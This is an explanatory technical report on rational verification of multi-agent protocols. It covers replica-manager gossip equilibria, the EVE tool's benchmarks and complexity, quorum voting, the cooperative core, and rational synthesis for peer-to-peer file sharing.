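How much the managers' goals affect a client depends on which managers it can reach. In the design behind the model, clients send queries and updates through front-end servers. If the front end can contact any manager, the client waits at most one round to find one in service mode, even if the managers behave irrationally. But a client tied to a single manager has to wait for that manager to return from gossip, which depends on the other managers' goals.

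Even then, the guarantee doesn't limit how long clients wait. For any number k, there is an equilibrium in which manager 1 switches to gossip at once, waits k rounds while manager 2 serves its own clients, and repeats this forever. Manager 1's clients get their turn infinitely often, but the waits may be too long for the service to be useful.

### Changing the goal

An owner who earns money from clients might not care about gossip at all. In this variant, the goal of manager i becomes GF s_i, which means serving infinitely often. This report again provides its own analysis of this variant and the next.

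Each manager can force the new goal by never leaving service, so every manager serves infinitely often in every equilibrium. But in one equilibrium, all managers stay in service for ever and no gossip takes place. Every manager's goal holds, so none has a reason to deviate. Subgame perfection doesn't remove this equilibrium, because it involves no threats, and never leaving service is the best each manager can do from every point that play could reach.

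Gossip also becomes risky under this goal, because if manager 1 switches to gossip in the two-manager system, manager 2 can keep manager 1 waiting for ever without making itself worse off. The managers can still alternate between service and gossip in equilibrium, so the answer to E-Nash for regular gossip is yes. The answer to A-Nash is no.

Giving each manager the goal GF s_i ∧ GF ¬s_i, which is everything the designer wants, makes the problem worse, because no manager can force this goal. A manager has to enter gossip mode to achieve it, and the others can leave it waiting there for ever. If the others stay in service whenever they have the choice, manager i can complete at most one more exchange from any state. After that it either serves for ever or waits for ever, and it fails to achieve its goal in both cases.

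Every state is therefore in every manager's punishment region, and every run is an equilibrium run. These include the run in which everyone serves for ever and fails, and the run in which manager 1 waits in vain from the second round onwards.

| Goal of manager i | Can it force the goal? | Equilibrium runs | Does every manager always gossip infinitely often? | Does every manager always serve infinitely often? |
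|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF ¬s_i | yes | all possible runs on which every manager gossips infinitely often | yes | yes |
| GF s_i | yes | all possible runs on which every manager serves infinitely often | no | yes |
| GF s_i ∧ GF ¬s_i | no | all possible runs | no | no |

Each manager's original goal is only to gossip, which is half of the specification. This goal works because the transition rules ensure that if all managers gossip regularly, they all provide service regularly too. If their goal is service instead, nothing in the rules makes them gossip.

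### How EVE decides such questions

Hand proofs of this kind require someone to notice a forcing strategy. EVE does not, and it also handles games in which some agents fail to achieve their goals in equilibrium. It uses parity games, a standard tool for questions about infinite runs. In a parity game, two players move a token forever along the edges of a finite graph. Each state in the graph has a number, and the first player wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

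EVE proceeds in four steps.

1. It converts every agent's LTL goal into an automaton that reads the run and outputs a number in each round. The goal holds exactly when the smallest number that the automaton outputs infinitely often is even. EVE then joins these automata to the original graph, so that a state also records how far each goal has progressed. The agents' actions stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria.

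2. It guesses which agents win, and tries every possible set if necessary. With n agents there are 2^n guesses.

3. For each agent j that the guess marks as a loser, it computes the punishment region by solving a parity game in which the other agents, as a team, choose first in each round and j replies. EVE then deletes every state that lies outside the region of some loser, and every combination of actions that fails the previous section's test for equilibrium runs.

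4. It searches what is left of the graph for a run on which all the supposed winners achieve their goals. If it finds one, that run is an equilibrium run. EVE can also assemble the strategies that sustain it.

To answer E-Nash for a formula φ, EVE adds an automaton for φ in the last step and requires the run to satisfy φ as well. For A-Nash, it does the same with ¬φ.

The two-manager system is small enough to work through by hand. With the goal GF ¬s_i, the automaton for manager i can output 0 when the manager is in gossip mode and 1 when it is in service mode. Neither manager can be punished from any state, so both punishment regions are empty. Guessing that either manager loses therefore removes the whole graph, which leaves only the guess that both win. The search then finds the run that alternates between SS and GG.

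With the goal GF s_i, the punishment region of manager 1 is the single state GS, where manager 2 can keep manager 1 waiting. The game starts in SS, which is outside that region, so again no guess with a loser succeeds. The search can now return any of several runs, including the one that never leaves SS. When the goal combines service and gossip, the punishment regions contain every state, so even the guess that both managers lose deletes nothing, and the run that stays in SS passes.

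### Timings from 2020

Gutierrez and colleagues ran the gossip model with two to eight managers and compared EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria in concurrent games but doesn't accept LTL goals. MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems, and its specification language can express that an equilibrium exists. They ran the experiments on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and a time limit of two hours. The table gives the times in seconds.

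| Managers | States | Transitions | EVE, non-emptiness | EVE, E-Nash | EVE, A-Nash | PRALINE, non-emptiness | MCMAS, non-emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 3.51 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 760.65 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 2.30 | 35.80 | 25.77 | 10.06 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.63 | 633.68 | 336.42 | 255.02 | over 7,200 |
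| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203.05 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | 5,156.48 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697.49 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

EVE was faster than PRALINE and MCMAS from four managers onwards, and was the only one to finish with eight. Its lead was even larger for E-Nash and A-Nash. With four managers, the E-Nash query took EVE 3.5 seconds, PRALINE about nine minutes and MCMAS about 54 minutes.

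The non-emptiness times are a fairer comparison than the times for those two questions. PRALINE and MCMAS don't support the two questions directly, so Gutierrez and colleagues gave these tools an enlarged game with the two extra agents described in the first section. They also had to translate the models into the tools' input languages, which can make a compact description much larger.

The tools can also give different answers. In EVE, a strategy can depend on the actions other agents took, while in PRALINE and MCMAS it can depend only on the resulting states. In a separate test with three agents and five states, EVE found a Nash equilibrium where the other two reported none. The gossip model avoids this problem because different choices always lead to different states, so the states reveal the actions.

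EVE's own running time grows steeply. Going from seven managers to eight triples the number of transitions but takes 23 times as long. Gutierrez and colleagues report that the bottleneck is constructing the parity game, and that EVE performs far better once that game exists. These results are from 2020. A faster computer could handle one or two more managers, but the running time would still grow steeply.

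### The complexity of rational verification

No algorithm can avoid this steep growth on all inputs. When goals and specification are LTL formulas, non-emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve them in time proportional to 2^(2^p), where p is a polynomial in the size of the input, and that they are at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a time bound. By comparison, ordinary model checking of LTL formulas is PSPACE-complete, so it can be done with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

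The running time of EVE's algorithm is polynomial in the number of states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the agents' goals. It grows by far the fastest with goal length, which suggests restricting the language in which agents state their goals.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, took this route. They studied GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas all have the form

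(GF ψ_1 ∧ … ∧ GF ψ_m) → (GF φ_1 ∧ … ∧ GF φ_n),

where each ψ and φ describes a single state and contains no temporal operators. The formula requires that if certain things happen infinitely often, certain other things do too. Starvation freedom for one agent, GF need_i → GF served_i, is a GR(1) formula, and so are the managers' goals GF ¬s_i and GF s_i.

They also considered agents that maximise a mean payoff, the long-run average of the numbers they collect along a run. These are the results for E-Nash:

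| Agents' goals | Specification | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

With GR(1) goals, checking an LTL specification against equilibrium runs is in the same complexity class as checking it against all runs. The PSPACE results carry over to A-Nash because the negation of an LTL formula is also an LTL formula. The results for GR(1) specifications don't carry over so easily, because the negation of a GR(1) formula is generally not a GR(1) formula.

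The 2022 results measure the input by the number of states. In the gossip model, eight managers already give 256 states, although each manager takes only a few lines to describe in SRML. For systems like this, an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states still needs time exponential in the number of managers.

All of this assumes that the agents can observe everything that happens. If they can't, and there are more than two of them, no algorithm can decide in general whether a Nash equilibrium exists. Real servers often can't see what the others are doing, but the hand proof still holds for them because a manager's forcing strategy depends only on the manager's own mode.

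### Newer tools check forcing

A model checker can test the forcing condition, and tools for doing so have improved since 2020. ATL\* is a temporal logic whose formulas can express that a group of agents has a joint strategy to guarantee some property, whatever the other agents do. If the group is a single agent and the property is its goal, the formula means that the agent can force its goal.

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model checker for this logic that also works by reduction to parity games. One benchmark tests whether each process competing for a shared resource under a scheduler can ensure, by its own choices, that it never waits for ever. With two processes, the model checker took 0.94 seconds and an extension of MCMAS took 0.15 seconds. With six, the model checker took 21 seconds and the MCMAS extension took nearly 17 hours. The property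 tested is weaker than starvation freedom, because a process may also stop waiting by giving up.

Checking forcing in ATL\* is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so the new tool doesn't lower the worst-case complexity. But a designer who checks forcing doesn't have to go through every possible set of winners. In the gossip model, where all managers are alike, one check is enough for each number of managers.

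In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) try to find the strategies faster. They limit agents to short lists of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. A language model, Qwen3-32B, is given the game and proposes a list, which a conventional model checker then tests. On a new collection of 4,211 problems, the combination was 92% accurate and handled games of up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents.

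The system accepts a strategy proposed by the language model only after the model checker has verified it, so users don't receive wrong strategies. If the language model finds no strategy, however, one may still exist. The approach looks for short rules, such as the manager's forcing strategy "if in service, switch to gossip".

Both tools can establish the condition of the forcing lemma, which settles the original gossip model, but neither searches for equilibria. For the combined goal of service and gossip, they can show only that no manager can force that goal. Showing that this leads to bad equilibria requires analysing punishment, by hand or with a tool such as EVE.

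### Who gossips with whom

The gossip model counts exchanges but doesn't say who takes part in them. With four managers, this leaves room for an equilibrium that defeats the purpose of gossip. Managers 1 and 2 gossip in every odd round, managers 3 and 4 in every even round, and all of them serve in between. Every manager gossips and serves infinitely often, so all the goals hold. But a change that a client makes at manager 1 never reaches managers 3 and 4. (With two or three managers such a split is impossible, because nobody can gossip alone and at least two are needed for each group.)

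The choice of partners is central to BAR Gossip, a live-streaming system that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built for untrusted peers. In peer-to-peer streaming, viewers pass parts of the stream to one another, so the broadcaster doesn't have to send everything to everyone. In *BAR Gossip*, Li, Clement and colleagues (2006) had in mind events ranging from academic conferences with a few dozen viewers to that year's American college basketball tournament, whose live streams drew over 150,000 users at their peak.

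The name refers to three types of participant. Byzantine peers may behave in any way, because they are malicious or broken. Altruistic peers follow the protocol even when it doesn't benefit them, and rational peers follow it only if it serves their interests. The replica managers are all rational in this sense, and their goals happen to favour gossip. A viewer at home, however, wants to receive the stream but gains nothing directly by sending it on.

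In ordinary gossip protocols, each peer picks its partners at random, which spreads data quickly and copes well with failures. Li and colleagues argue that this randomness also gives rational peers a way to exploit the protocol. A peer can contact the partner that suits it best and claim to have picked it at random, and nobody can prove otherwise.

BAR Gossip therefore replaces the random draw with a pseudo-random one that others can verify. Each peer's sequence of partners is computed deterministically, so others can detect when it contacts a peer it was not assigned. Li and colleagues present the system as the first peer-to-peer streaming application to guarantee predictable throughput and low latency when some peers are selfish and others malicious.

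Like the tie-breaking rule for the shared resource, this changes the protocol's rules. It removes a choice that peers could exploit and leaves their goals unchanged. A similar schedule for the four managers would keep mixing the two pairs, so the split could not last.

This report also extends the gossip model to Byzantine behaviour. Suppose that some managers behave arbitrarily while the others still pursue GF ¬s_i and are in equilibrium with one another. The forcing strategy works against any behaviour, so the rational managers still gossip infinitely often. The proof that a manager returns to service requires only one other manager that gossips infinitely often, so if at least two managers are rational, the rational ones keep serving their clients whatever the rest do.

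A system of two managers has no such reserve. If manager 2 breaks down and never gossips again, manager 1 eventually enters gossip mode and waits there forever. Manager 1's goal still holds, so the run counts as an equilibrium for it even though its clients starve.

Three managers keep the service running when one of them is malicious, but their data may be corrupted. If managers 1 and 2 gossip only with the malicious manager 3, every update between them passes through manager 3, which can alter it.

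## Quorum voting on access to shared data

When several servers hold copies of the same record, two processes may change different copies at once. The copies then conflict, and exchanging updates later does not settle which change should stand. Many systems prevent this with a quorum rule, under which a process may read or write the data only after enough voters agree. Any two majorities of the same voters overlap, so if each voter backs one request at a time, two requests cannot both succeed. David Gifford proposed such a protocol in 1979, in which every copy of the data carries a vote.

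In the 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues turn a modified version of Gifford's protocol into a game, their second test case for EVE after the gossip model. The players competing for access are also the voters, so each decides on its rivals' requests. The rules keep the data consistent, but whether any player starves depends on the players' choices.

### The queue and the vote

The n players ask for access in a fixed order. In state q_i, player i asks and all the other players simultaneously vote yes or no. If a majority votes yes, the game moves to q_0, where player i reads or writes the data. Otherwise it moves to q_(i+1) and the next player asks. The last player needs no votes, because q_n leads only to q_0. After each access, the voting restarts at q_1, no matter who used the data.

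Player i's goal is to get access infinitely often. In LTL this is GF(q_i ∧ X q_0), which means that infinitely often the game is in q_i and moves to q_0 in the next step.

The published rule requires a "majority of players in N", where N includes the requesting player. A request therefore needs ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 yes votes (half of n, rounded down, plus one), although only n − 1 players can vote. With three or four players, all the others must agree. With five, three of the four voters are enough. With two, no request can succeed by vote because it needs two votes and there is only one voter, so player 1 can never get access.

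The size of the model confirms that the requesting player has no vote. Gutierrez and colleagues report 1,280 transitions for eight players. The seven voters can vote in 128 ways in each of the eight queue states, which gives 1,024 transitions. The other 256 are the possible combinations of all eight players' actions in q_0.

### What the rules guarantee

Gutierrez and colleagues want the protocol to have three properties. With three or more players, they sort as follows:

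| Property | Possible runs | Nash equilibrium runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two players never use the data at once | all | all |
| The data stays available for updates infinitely often | all | all |
| Every player gets access infinitely often | some | some |

Exclusive access holds because only one player asks at a time. The last player's privilege guarantees regular updates. If all the other requests fail, the last one succeeds, so every run reaches q_0 at least once in every n + 1 steps. Gutierrez and colleagues test this with an E-Nash query for an equilibrium that leaves the data without updates forever. No such equilibrium exists, but neither does any such run, so an ordinary model checker would have been enough.

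The remaining property is starvation freedom. Gutierrez and colleagues list it as an A-Nash query and write that the properties are "automatically verified" in their experiments, but for this game they report only running times, not the answers that EVE returned. Najib's doctoral thesis on the same tool, *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), gives the same times. The experiment scripts in the tool's public repository, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*, likewise record times and graph sizes.

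EVE solves this game faster than the gossip model. With eight players, the A-Nash query took about 12 minutes, whereas the gossip version exceeded the two-hour limit from seven managers onwards. Eight voters need only nine states, compared with 256 for eight managers. Designers can't determine from running times whether any player starves, so they have to work it out from the rules.

### Equilibria in which players starve

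The following analysis is a hand derivation from the published rules, not a published result. Suppose every player always votes no. Every request fails except the last one, so player n gets access in every cycle and all the others starve. A starving player can change only its own votes, which apply to other players' requests, so its own request still receives only no votes. Player n already achieves its goal. No player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium for any number of players.

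Now suppose that five players always vote yes. Player 1 asks first and gets access, the voting restarts, and player 1 gets access again. Players 2 to 5 never get to ask. Player 2 would like to stop player 1, but if it votes no, three yes votes remain, and three are enough. The same holds for players 3, 4 and 5, so this is also an equilibrium. It starves players 2 to 5, including everyone the first equilibrium served.

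With three or four players, universal agreement is not an equilibrium, because a single no vote defeats a request. Player 2 can therefore reject player 1's request and obtain access itself in the next step.

Subgame perfection does not remove either of these bad equilibria. The votes are fixed in advance and contain no threats. From every point that play could reach, a player cannot change its own votes to achieve a goal it would otherwise miss.

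The test from the section on the shared resource determines which runs are equilibrium runs. The other players can punish any player except the last by refusing its requests forever. They can punish the last player by always granting player 1's request, provided they have enough votes without the last player's help. That leaves n − 2 voters, which is enough when there are at least five players. In that case, every player's punishment region contains every state, so every possible run is an equilibrium run and assuming rationality rules out none of them.

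With three or four players, the last player can veto every request but its own and so force its goal. The equilibrium runs are then exactly the possible runs on which the last player gets access infinitely often, so the others may still starve.

Under the published description, therefore, the claim that every player gets access infinitely often in all equilibria is false. This holds however "majority" is read. Universal refusal would still be an equilibrium if the threshold were a majority of the voters instead of all players. It would also remain one if the requesting player could vote under the published threshold, since its single yes would not be a majority.

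The model that EVE checked could differ from the description in some deeper way, but a small change to the formula could also produce a positive answer. Replacing "and" with an implication gives GF(q_i → X q_0), which holds on every run with two or more players because the implication is true whenever another player is asking.

Starvation freedom holds in some equilibria. With three or more players, the voters can agree on a rotation in which they approve player 1 in one cycle, player 2 in the next, and so on. All goals hold, so nobody has a reason to deviate. For starvation freedom, the answer to E-Nash is therefore yes and to A-Nash no.

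### No player decides on its own request

The players' goals look similar to those in the other two cases, where each agent wanted to use a resource or to gossip infinitely often, but a player here has no direct way to get access, because its votes affect every player's request except its own. In the other cases, a replica manager can switch itself to gossip mode, and a process under the tie-breaking rule can ask for the resource and be sure of a turn.

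Player 1 asks for access first in every cycle, so it gets to ask infinitely often however it votes. The other players alone decide whether it succeeds. Unless they make their votes depend on how player 1 votes, it has no reason to prefer one way of voting to another.

Players further back have a reason to vote, but it works against the designer. They can ask only if every request ahead of theirs fails, so they benefit when those requests fail. Suppose that each player in a five-player system refuses all requests from players ahead of it. Players 1, 2 and 3 can then never collect enough votes, and player 4 can get access only if all three of them vote for it.

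A player has a selfish reason to approve a request ahead of its own only if it expects the favour to be returned. The rotation can work if players refuse anyone who has refused them. Both this arrangement and permanent refusal can be Nash equilibria, so equilibrium alone does not determine which one the players will adopt.

### Groups and the core

One vote rarely changes the outcome, but several votes together can. Najib named cooperative games, in which players can act as a team, as a topic for future work. In *Cooperative concurrent games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) extended rational verification to games whose players can make binding agreements. They assume that something outside the game, such as a contract, enforces those agreements.

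Their main concept is the core. Take one strategy for each player and consider the run that results. A group of players has a beneficial deviation if it meets two conditions:

- Every member of the group fails to achieve its goal on that run.
- The members have joint strategies with which they all achieve their goals, whatever the players outside the group do.

The core contains every combination of strategies from which no group has a beneficial deviation. E-Core is the question of whether a formula holds for some member of the core, and A-Core is the question of whether it holds for all of them.

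Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate how the core differs from Nash equilibrium with two players who each control one bit. Each wants both bits to be true forever. If both keep their bits false, neither can achieve this alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Together they can set both bits to true, so the equilibrium is not in the core.

The same reasoning fixes the problem with the shared goal when two processes compete for one resource. If either process starves, both fail to achieve the goal, and together they can switch to taking turns. The core therefore contains only strategies that lead to starvation-free runs, even though every possible run was an equilibrium run.

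A strong Nash equilibrium also rules out deviations by groups, but it assumes that players outside the group continue as before. Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) consider this assumption implausible when players can cooperate, because outsiders would react. They define the core by assuming that outsiders react in whatever way hurts the group most.

The five players who always vote yes show how much this matters. Suppose players 2, 3 and 4 form a group while players 1 and 5 keep voting yes. The three can block player 1 in every cycle, and two of them can block the third when it is not that player's turn, so they can take turns using the data. If players 1 and 5 vote against the group instead, each member receives only two yes votes and fails to get access. A group of three is therefore enough to upset a strong Nash equilibrium here, but the core requires a group of four.

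### How large a group has to be

Let m = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 be the number of yes votes a request for access to the data needs. A member of a group can count only on the votes of the other members, so the group needs at least m + 1 members to approve every member's request without outside votes.

That number is also sufficient. Whenever a member's turn comes, the other members supply the m votes. When the group wants to pass over a request, its members vote no, and the outsiders have too few votes to approve it. The group can therefore serve its members one after another, whatever the outsiders do.

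The definition also requires every member of the group to be a loser on the original run. If everyone always votes no, there are n − 1 losers, so the group exists only if n − 1 is at least m + 1. With three players, the group needs three losers but there are only two. With four players, it needs four but there are only three, and with five players, it needs four and there are four. Under the published majority rule, losing players can therefore vote themselves access despite opposition from all the other players when there are at least five players in total.

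| Players | Yes votes needed | Losing group needed | Most players that can starve in a Nash equilibrium | Most players that can starve in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | impossible | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | impossible | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

With three or four players, the only beneficial deviation is the last player's veto. This already restricts the Nash equilibria, so allowing groups to deviate changes nothing. With five or more players, the core excludes both universal refusal and universal agreement, because each leaves n − 1 losers.

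Starvation is still possible. In a system of five, players 4 and 5 can take turns while players 1, 2 and 3 never get access. Each of the three starved players can get only two votes from the other two, and players 4 and 5 can refuse to supply the third. No beneficial deviation exists, so the arrangement is in the core. In general, as many players can starve as there are votes needed for a request, which is about half the players in a large system.

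This result fits a general lemma in the 2023 paper. If a group can force the goals of all its members together, in every outcome in the core at least one member achieves its goal. Any four of the five players form such a group, so every set of four contains a winner and there are at most three losers.

The agreement also has to bind its members, because a member that has just had its turn gains nothing further by voting for the others. When players 1 to 4 unite against a hostile player 5, each request needs the votes of all three other members, so a single refusal blocks it. The power to admit members also lets the group lock out player 5, a danger discussed again in the section on exchanging goods.

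### Winners who could help but need not

A deviation counts as beneficial only if every member of the deviating group is a loser, meaning a player that does not already achieve its goal. Suppose there are four players and only player 4 gets access. If all four agreed to take turns, players 1, 2 and 3 would gain and player 4 would still get access infinitely often. This is not a beneficial deviation, because player 4 already achieves its goal.

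Under a weaker condition, where some members must gain and none may lose, all the players together could switch to the rotation on any run that starves someone. With three or more players, only starvation-free runs would then be stable. Whether the voting game has bad stable outcomes depends on whether a winner will help others when it loses nothing by doing so. Goals of the form GF don't determine this, because access every cycle and access once in a thousand cycles satisfy them equally.

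One can object that the worst-case definition lets outsiders react irrationally, purely to spite the group. Gutierrez and colleagues share this concern and also study deviations that need to succeed only against credible reactions, meaning reactions that leave the reacting players no worse off than before. This change does not help in the systems of three or four players, because the last player can refuse every request and keep its own access, which makes refusing a credible reaction.

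Suppose every player shares the designer's goal that all players get access infinitely often. Starvation freedom then holds throughout the core, but not in every Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, universal refusal is still a Nash equilibrium because one changed vote cannot give the others access. The core excludes any outcome in which someone starves, because every player then misses the goal and together they can adopt the rotation. The designer needs both the shared goal and binding agreements, since the core still allows starvation when players have individual goals.

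### What A-Core can promise

The core is never empty, so a positive answer to A-Core is never vacuous, unlike a positive answer to A-Nash, which can be. The proof starts from an arbitrary choice of strategies. Whenever some group of losers has a beneficial deviation, that group deviates. Its members then achieve their goals whatever the others do, so they remain winners, and any later group must consist of other players. Since there are only finitely many players, this process ends with a choice of strategies in the core.

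The core can contain strategy pairs that are not Nash equilibria. In the game of two bits, where one player wants the bits to match and the other wants them to differ, no Nash equilibrium exists. Yet every pair of strategies is in the core, because neither player can force its goal whatever the other chooses, and they can never both win. A property that holds in all Nash equilibria may therefore fail in the core, so a designer who expects binding agreements has to check it separately.

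Gutierrez and colleagues prove that E-Core and A-Core are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals and more than one player, which makes the check as hard in the worst case as the one for Nash equilibria. They translate both problems into ATL\*, a logic for expressing what groups of players can force, so in principle existing ATL\* model checkers can be used to decide them.

### A rule that protects every player

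A designer who cannot rely on agreements can change the protocol instead. For example, the protocol can give every second access, without a vote, to the player that has waited longest. While player i waits, each of these accesses goes to a player that has waited longer, and that player then ranks behind player i. After at most n − 1 of them, player i has waited longest and gets the next one. Every player therefore gets access at least once in any 2n consecutive accesses.

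This guarantee holds on every possible run, whatever the players want and whichever groups they form. It also limits the wait, which the original goals did not. In exchange, the voters give up control over half of all accesses, so the rule suits a system in which votes only set the order of access. If the voters must be able to permanently block a faulty or malicious process from the data, the designer cannot guarantee access to every player.

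## File sharing under a controller

Someone had to inspect the voting protocol's rules and invent a better protocol. Synthesis automates this work. An algorithm takes a specification and constructs a system that meets it. In the version that Pnueli and Roni Rosner introduced for LTL, the system sets some signals, its environment sets the others, and the system must meet its specification whatever the environment does.

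A program often cannot guarantee its goal in a hostile environment. In a peer-to-peer network, for example, it can download nothing if everyone else refuses to upload. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) therefore replaces the hostile environment with agents that have their own goals.

The example network has two peers, and the algorithm constructs one of them, peer 0. In each round, peer i decides whether to upload (u_i) and whether to try to download (d_i), and a download succeeds only if the other peer is uploading. The goals are GF(d_0 ∧ u_1) for peer 0 and GF(d_1 ∧ u_0) for peer 1. Peer 0 cannot force its goal, but it can announce that it will play tit for tat, uploading in the first round and then copying peer 1's upload decision from the previous round. Peer 1 can then download infinitely often only if it also uploads infinitely often. If peer 1 achieves its goal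 and peer 0 keeps trying to download, peer 0 achieves its goal too.

Peer 1 can force its goal against tit for tat by always uploading and always trying to download. By the forcing lemma, it therefore achieves that goal in every equilibrium, and so does peer 0. A designer cannot count on this when the environment has two or more agents, because they may settle into a bad equilibrium among themselves.

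### Two forms of rational synthesis

Fisman and colleagues use the cooperative form of rational synthesis, in which the algorithm produces a strategy for the system and suggests one for each agent around it. Together, these strategies must produce a run that satisfies the system's specification and leave no agent able to gain by deviating alone. The system never deviates, because the designer controls it.

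It assumes that agents follow a suggestion whenever they have no reason to do otherwise. Fisman and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a standard published by a body such as the IEEE, the engineering association. A programmer expects his program to deal with others that implement the standard, so if the standard is a Nash equilibrium, he has no incentive to depart from it.

Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, consider this too optimistic for many systems. The designer may be unable to send the agents a suggestion, and the agents may choose a different equilibrium that suits them just as well. In the non-cooperative form, which they call strong rational synthesis, the algorithm returns a strategy for the system only, and the specification must hold in every equilibrium the agents could reach given that strategy.

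Once the designer has fixed a controller, the agents play an ordinary game among themselves. Cooperative synthesis is the problem of finding a controller for which the answer to E-Nash in that game is yes. Non-cooperative synthesis is the same problem with A-Nash in place of E-Nash.

The two forms can give different answers even when the agents don't depend on one another. In another example by Kupferman and colleagues, one agent controls p and q and wants at least one of them to happen eventually. A second agent controls r and s and wants the same for those. The system's goal is p and r. The designer can suggest p and r, which would satisfy both agents. But q and s would satisfy them equally well, and the system can't change that because their goals don't depend on what it does.

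In real systems, often only some agents follow the strategy the designer suggests. In a file-sharing network, for example, some users might run the recommended program while others run modified versions. Kupferman and Shenwald (2022), in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, allow for this by letting the designer suggest strategies to some agents and not to others. Their definition can also represent an enemy as an agent whose goal is for the system's specification to fail.

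### Two peers and a controller

Kupferman and colleagues also moved file sharing into a setting with a separate controller. Peer 1 and peer 2 each decide in every round whether to upload. The controller sets the signals d_1 and d_2, which determine whether peer 1 and peer 2 can download. Each peer's goal is GF d_i, to download infinitely often. The controller's specification is

G(¬u_1 → X ¬d_2) ∧ G(¬u_2 → X ¬d_1) ∧ GF u_1 ∧ GF u_2.

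The first half is a download rule that lets a peer download only if the other uploaded in the previous round. The second half requires both peers to upload infinitely often. Starvation freedom, GF d_1 ∧ GF d_2, follows if the controller allows every download that the rule permits.

Classical synthesis fails here because hostile peers never upload, but cooperative synthesis succeeds. The controller allows every permitted download and suggests tit for tat to both peers. Both then upload in every round and download from the second round onwards, and neither can gain by deviating.

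With goals of this kind, the two peers would also be in equilibrium if they uploaded in every round, but tit for tat protects them from each other. If one peer uploads unconditionally, the other can stop uploading and still download forever. Against tit for tat, a peer that stops uploading for good soon loses its own downloads, so it can't starve its partner without starving itself. The pair of tit-for-tat strategies is therefore a secure equilibrium, as it is for the two processes that take turns with a shared resource.

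Tit for tat copes badly with accidents, however. If one peer misses a single upload, the partner copies the omission a round later, and from then on they upload in alternate rounds. If both miss the same round, neither ever uploads again. The strategies are not subgame-perfect for this reason. After such a double failure, either peer could restart the exchange by uploading in every round, but tit for tat tells it to wait for the other. (These remarks on tit for tat are hand derivations, as is the analysis of the controllers below, except where a source is named.)

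### When nobody uploads

Kupferman and colleagues point out that, under the same controller, neither peer ever uploading is also an equilibrium. If peer 1 starts to upload, peer 2 can download but peer 1 still can't, because its downloads depend on peer 2. The run in which neither uploads violates the specification and starves both peers. Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium, since a peer whose partner never uploads cannot improve its own outcome at any point in play.

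Every run that this controller allows is an equilibrium run. Either peer can punish the other by refusing to upload from then on, so each peer's punishment region contains every state. In one of these equilibria, peer 2 uploads in every round while peer 1 only downloads.

Kupferman and colleagues conclude that non-cooperative synthesis has no solution for this example. Their argument rules out only one controller, but it extends to any controller that obeys the download rule on every run. If peer 2 never uploads, such a controller can't let peer 1 download after the first round, whatever peer 1 does. "Nobody ever uploads" is therefore an equilibrium under every such controller. When the controller has no files of its own, the rule is a physical constraint that no program can avoid.

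The game still makes the peers look too cooperative, because it assumes that uploading doesn't lower their payoff. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Incentives in Content Production and Sharing* (2009) drops that assumption. Its peers produce content and decide how much of it to share, with no scheme to reward or enforce sharing. Uploading then lowers a peer's payoff and brings it nothing in return, so no peer shares anything, however small the loss. Each ends up with only what it would have had alone, even though the network could be valuable to all of them. The paper offers this as an explanation of the free riding that researchers observed on Napster and Gnutella, two early file-sharing networks. Viewers in BAR Gossip have the same reason not to pass on the stream.

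### A controller with its own copy

The designer can break the deadlock by giving the controller a copy of the files. A peer can then download even if the other uploads nothing, so the download rule is no longer needed and the specification reduces to GF u_1 ∧ GF u_2. The new controller lets peer i download in the next round exactly when peer i has just uploaded.

Each peer can now force its goal of downloading infinitely often by uploading infinitely often. This is the only way to achieve the goal, because a peer must upload for every download. By the forcing lemma, both peers download infinitely often in every equilibrium, so both also upload infinitely often. Equilibria exist, for instance when both peers always upload. The controller therefore solves the non-cooperative problem using only one bit of memory per peer.

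The peers no longer need tit for tat or any other threat. Uploading in every round is a dominant strategy, meaning that a peer can't do better with another strategy, whatever its partner does. A peer that follows this strategy is also safe from a partner that breaks down or turns malicious.

The controller has to govern all downloads, including those directly from one peer to the other. Suppose it checks only the downloads from its own copy. Peer 2 uploads in every round and peer 1 never does. Peer 1 downloads from peer 2, and peer 2 downloads from the controller as a reward for uploading. Both achieve their goals, so this is an equilibrium. Neither peer starves in any equilibrium of this game, but some equilibria violate the specification.

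A stricter controller can even satisfy the original specification, download rule included, in every equilibrium. It works as follows:

- As long as the peers have always acted alike, it lets both download after a round in which both uploaded, and neither after a round in which neither did.
- If exactly one peer uploads in some round, that peer can download in every later round, from the controller's copy if necessary. The other can never download again.

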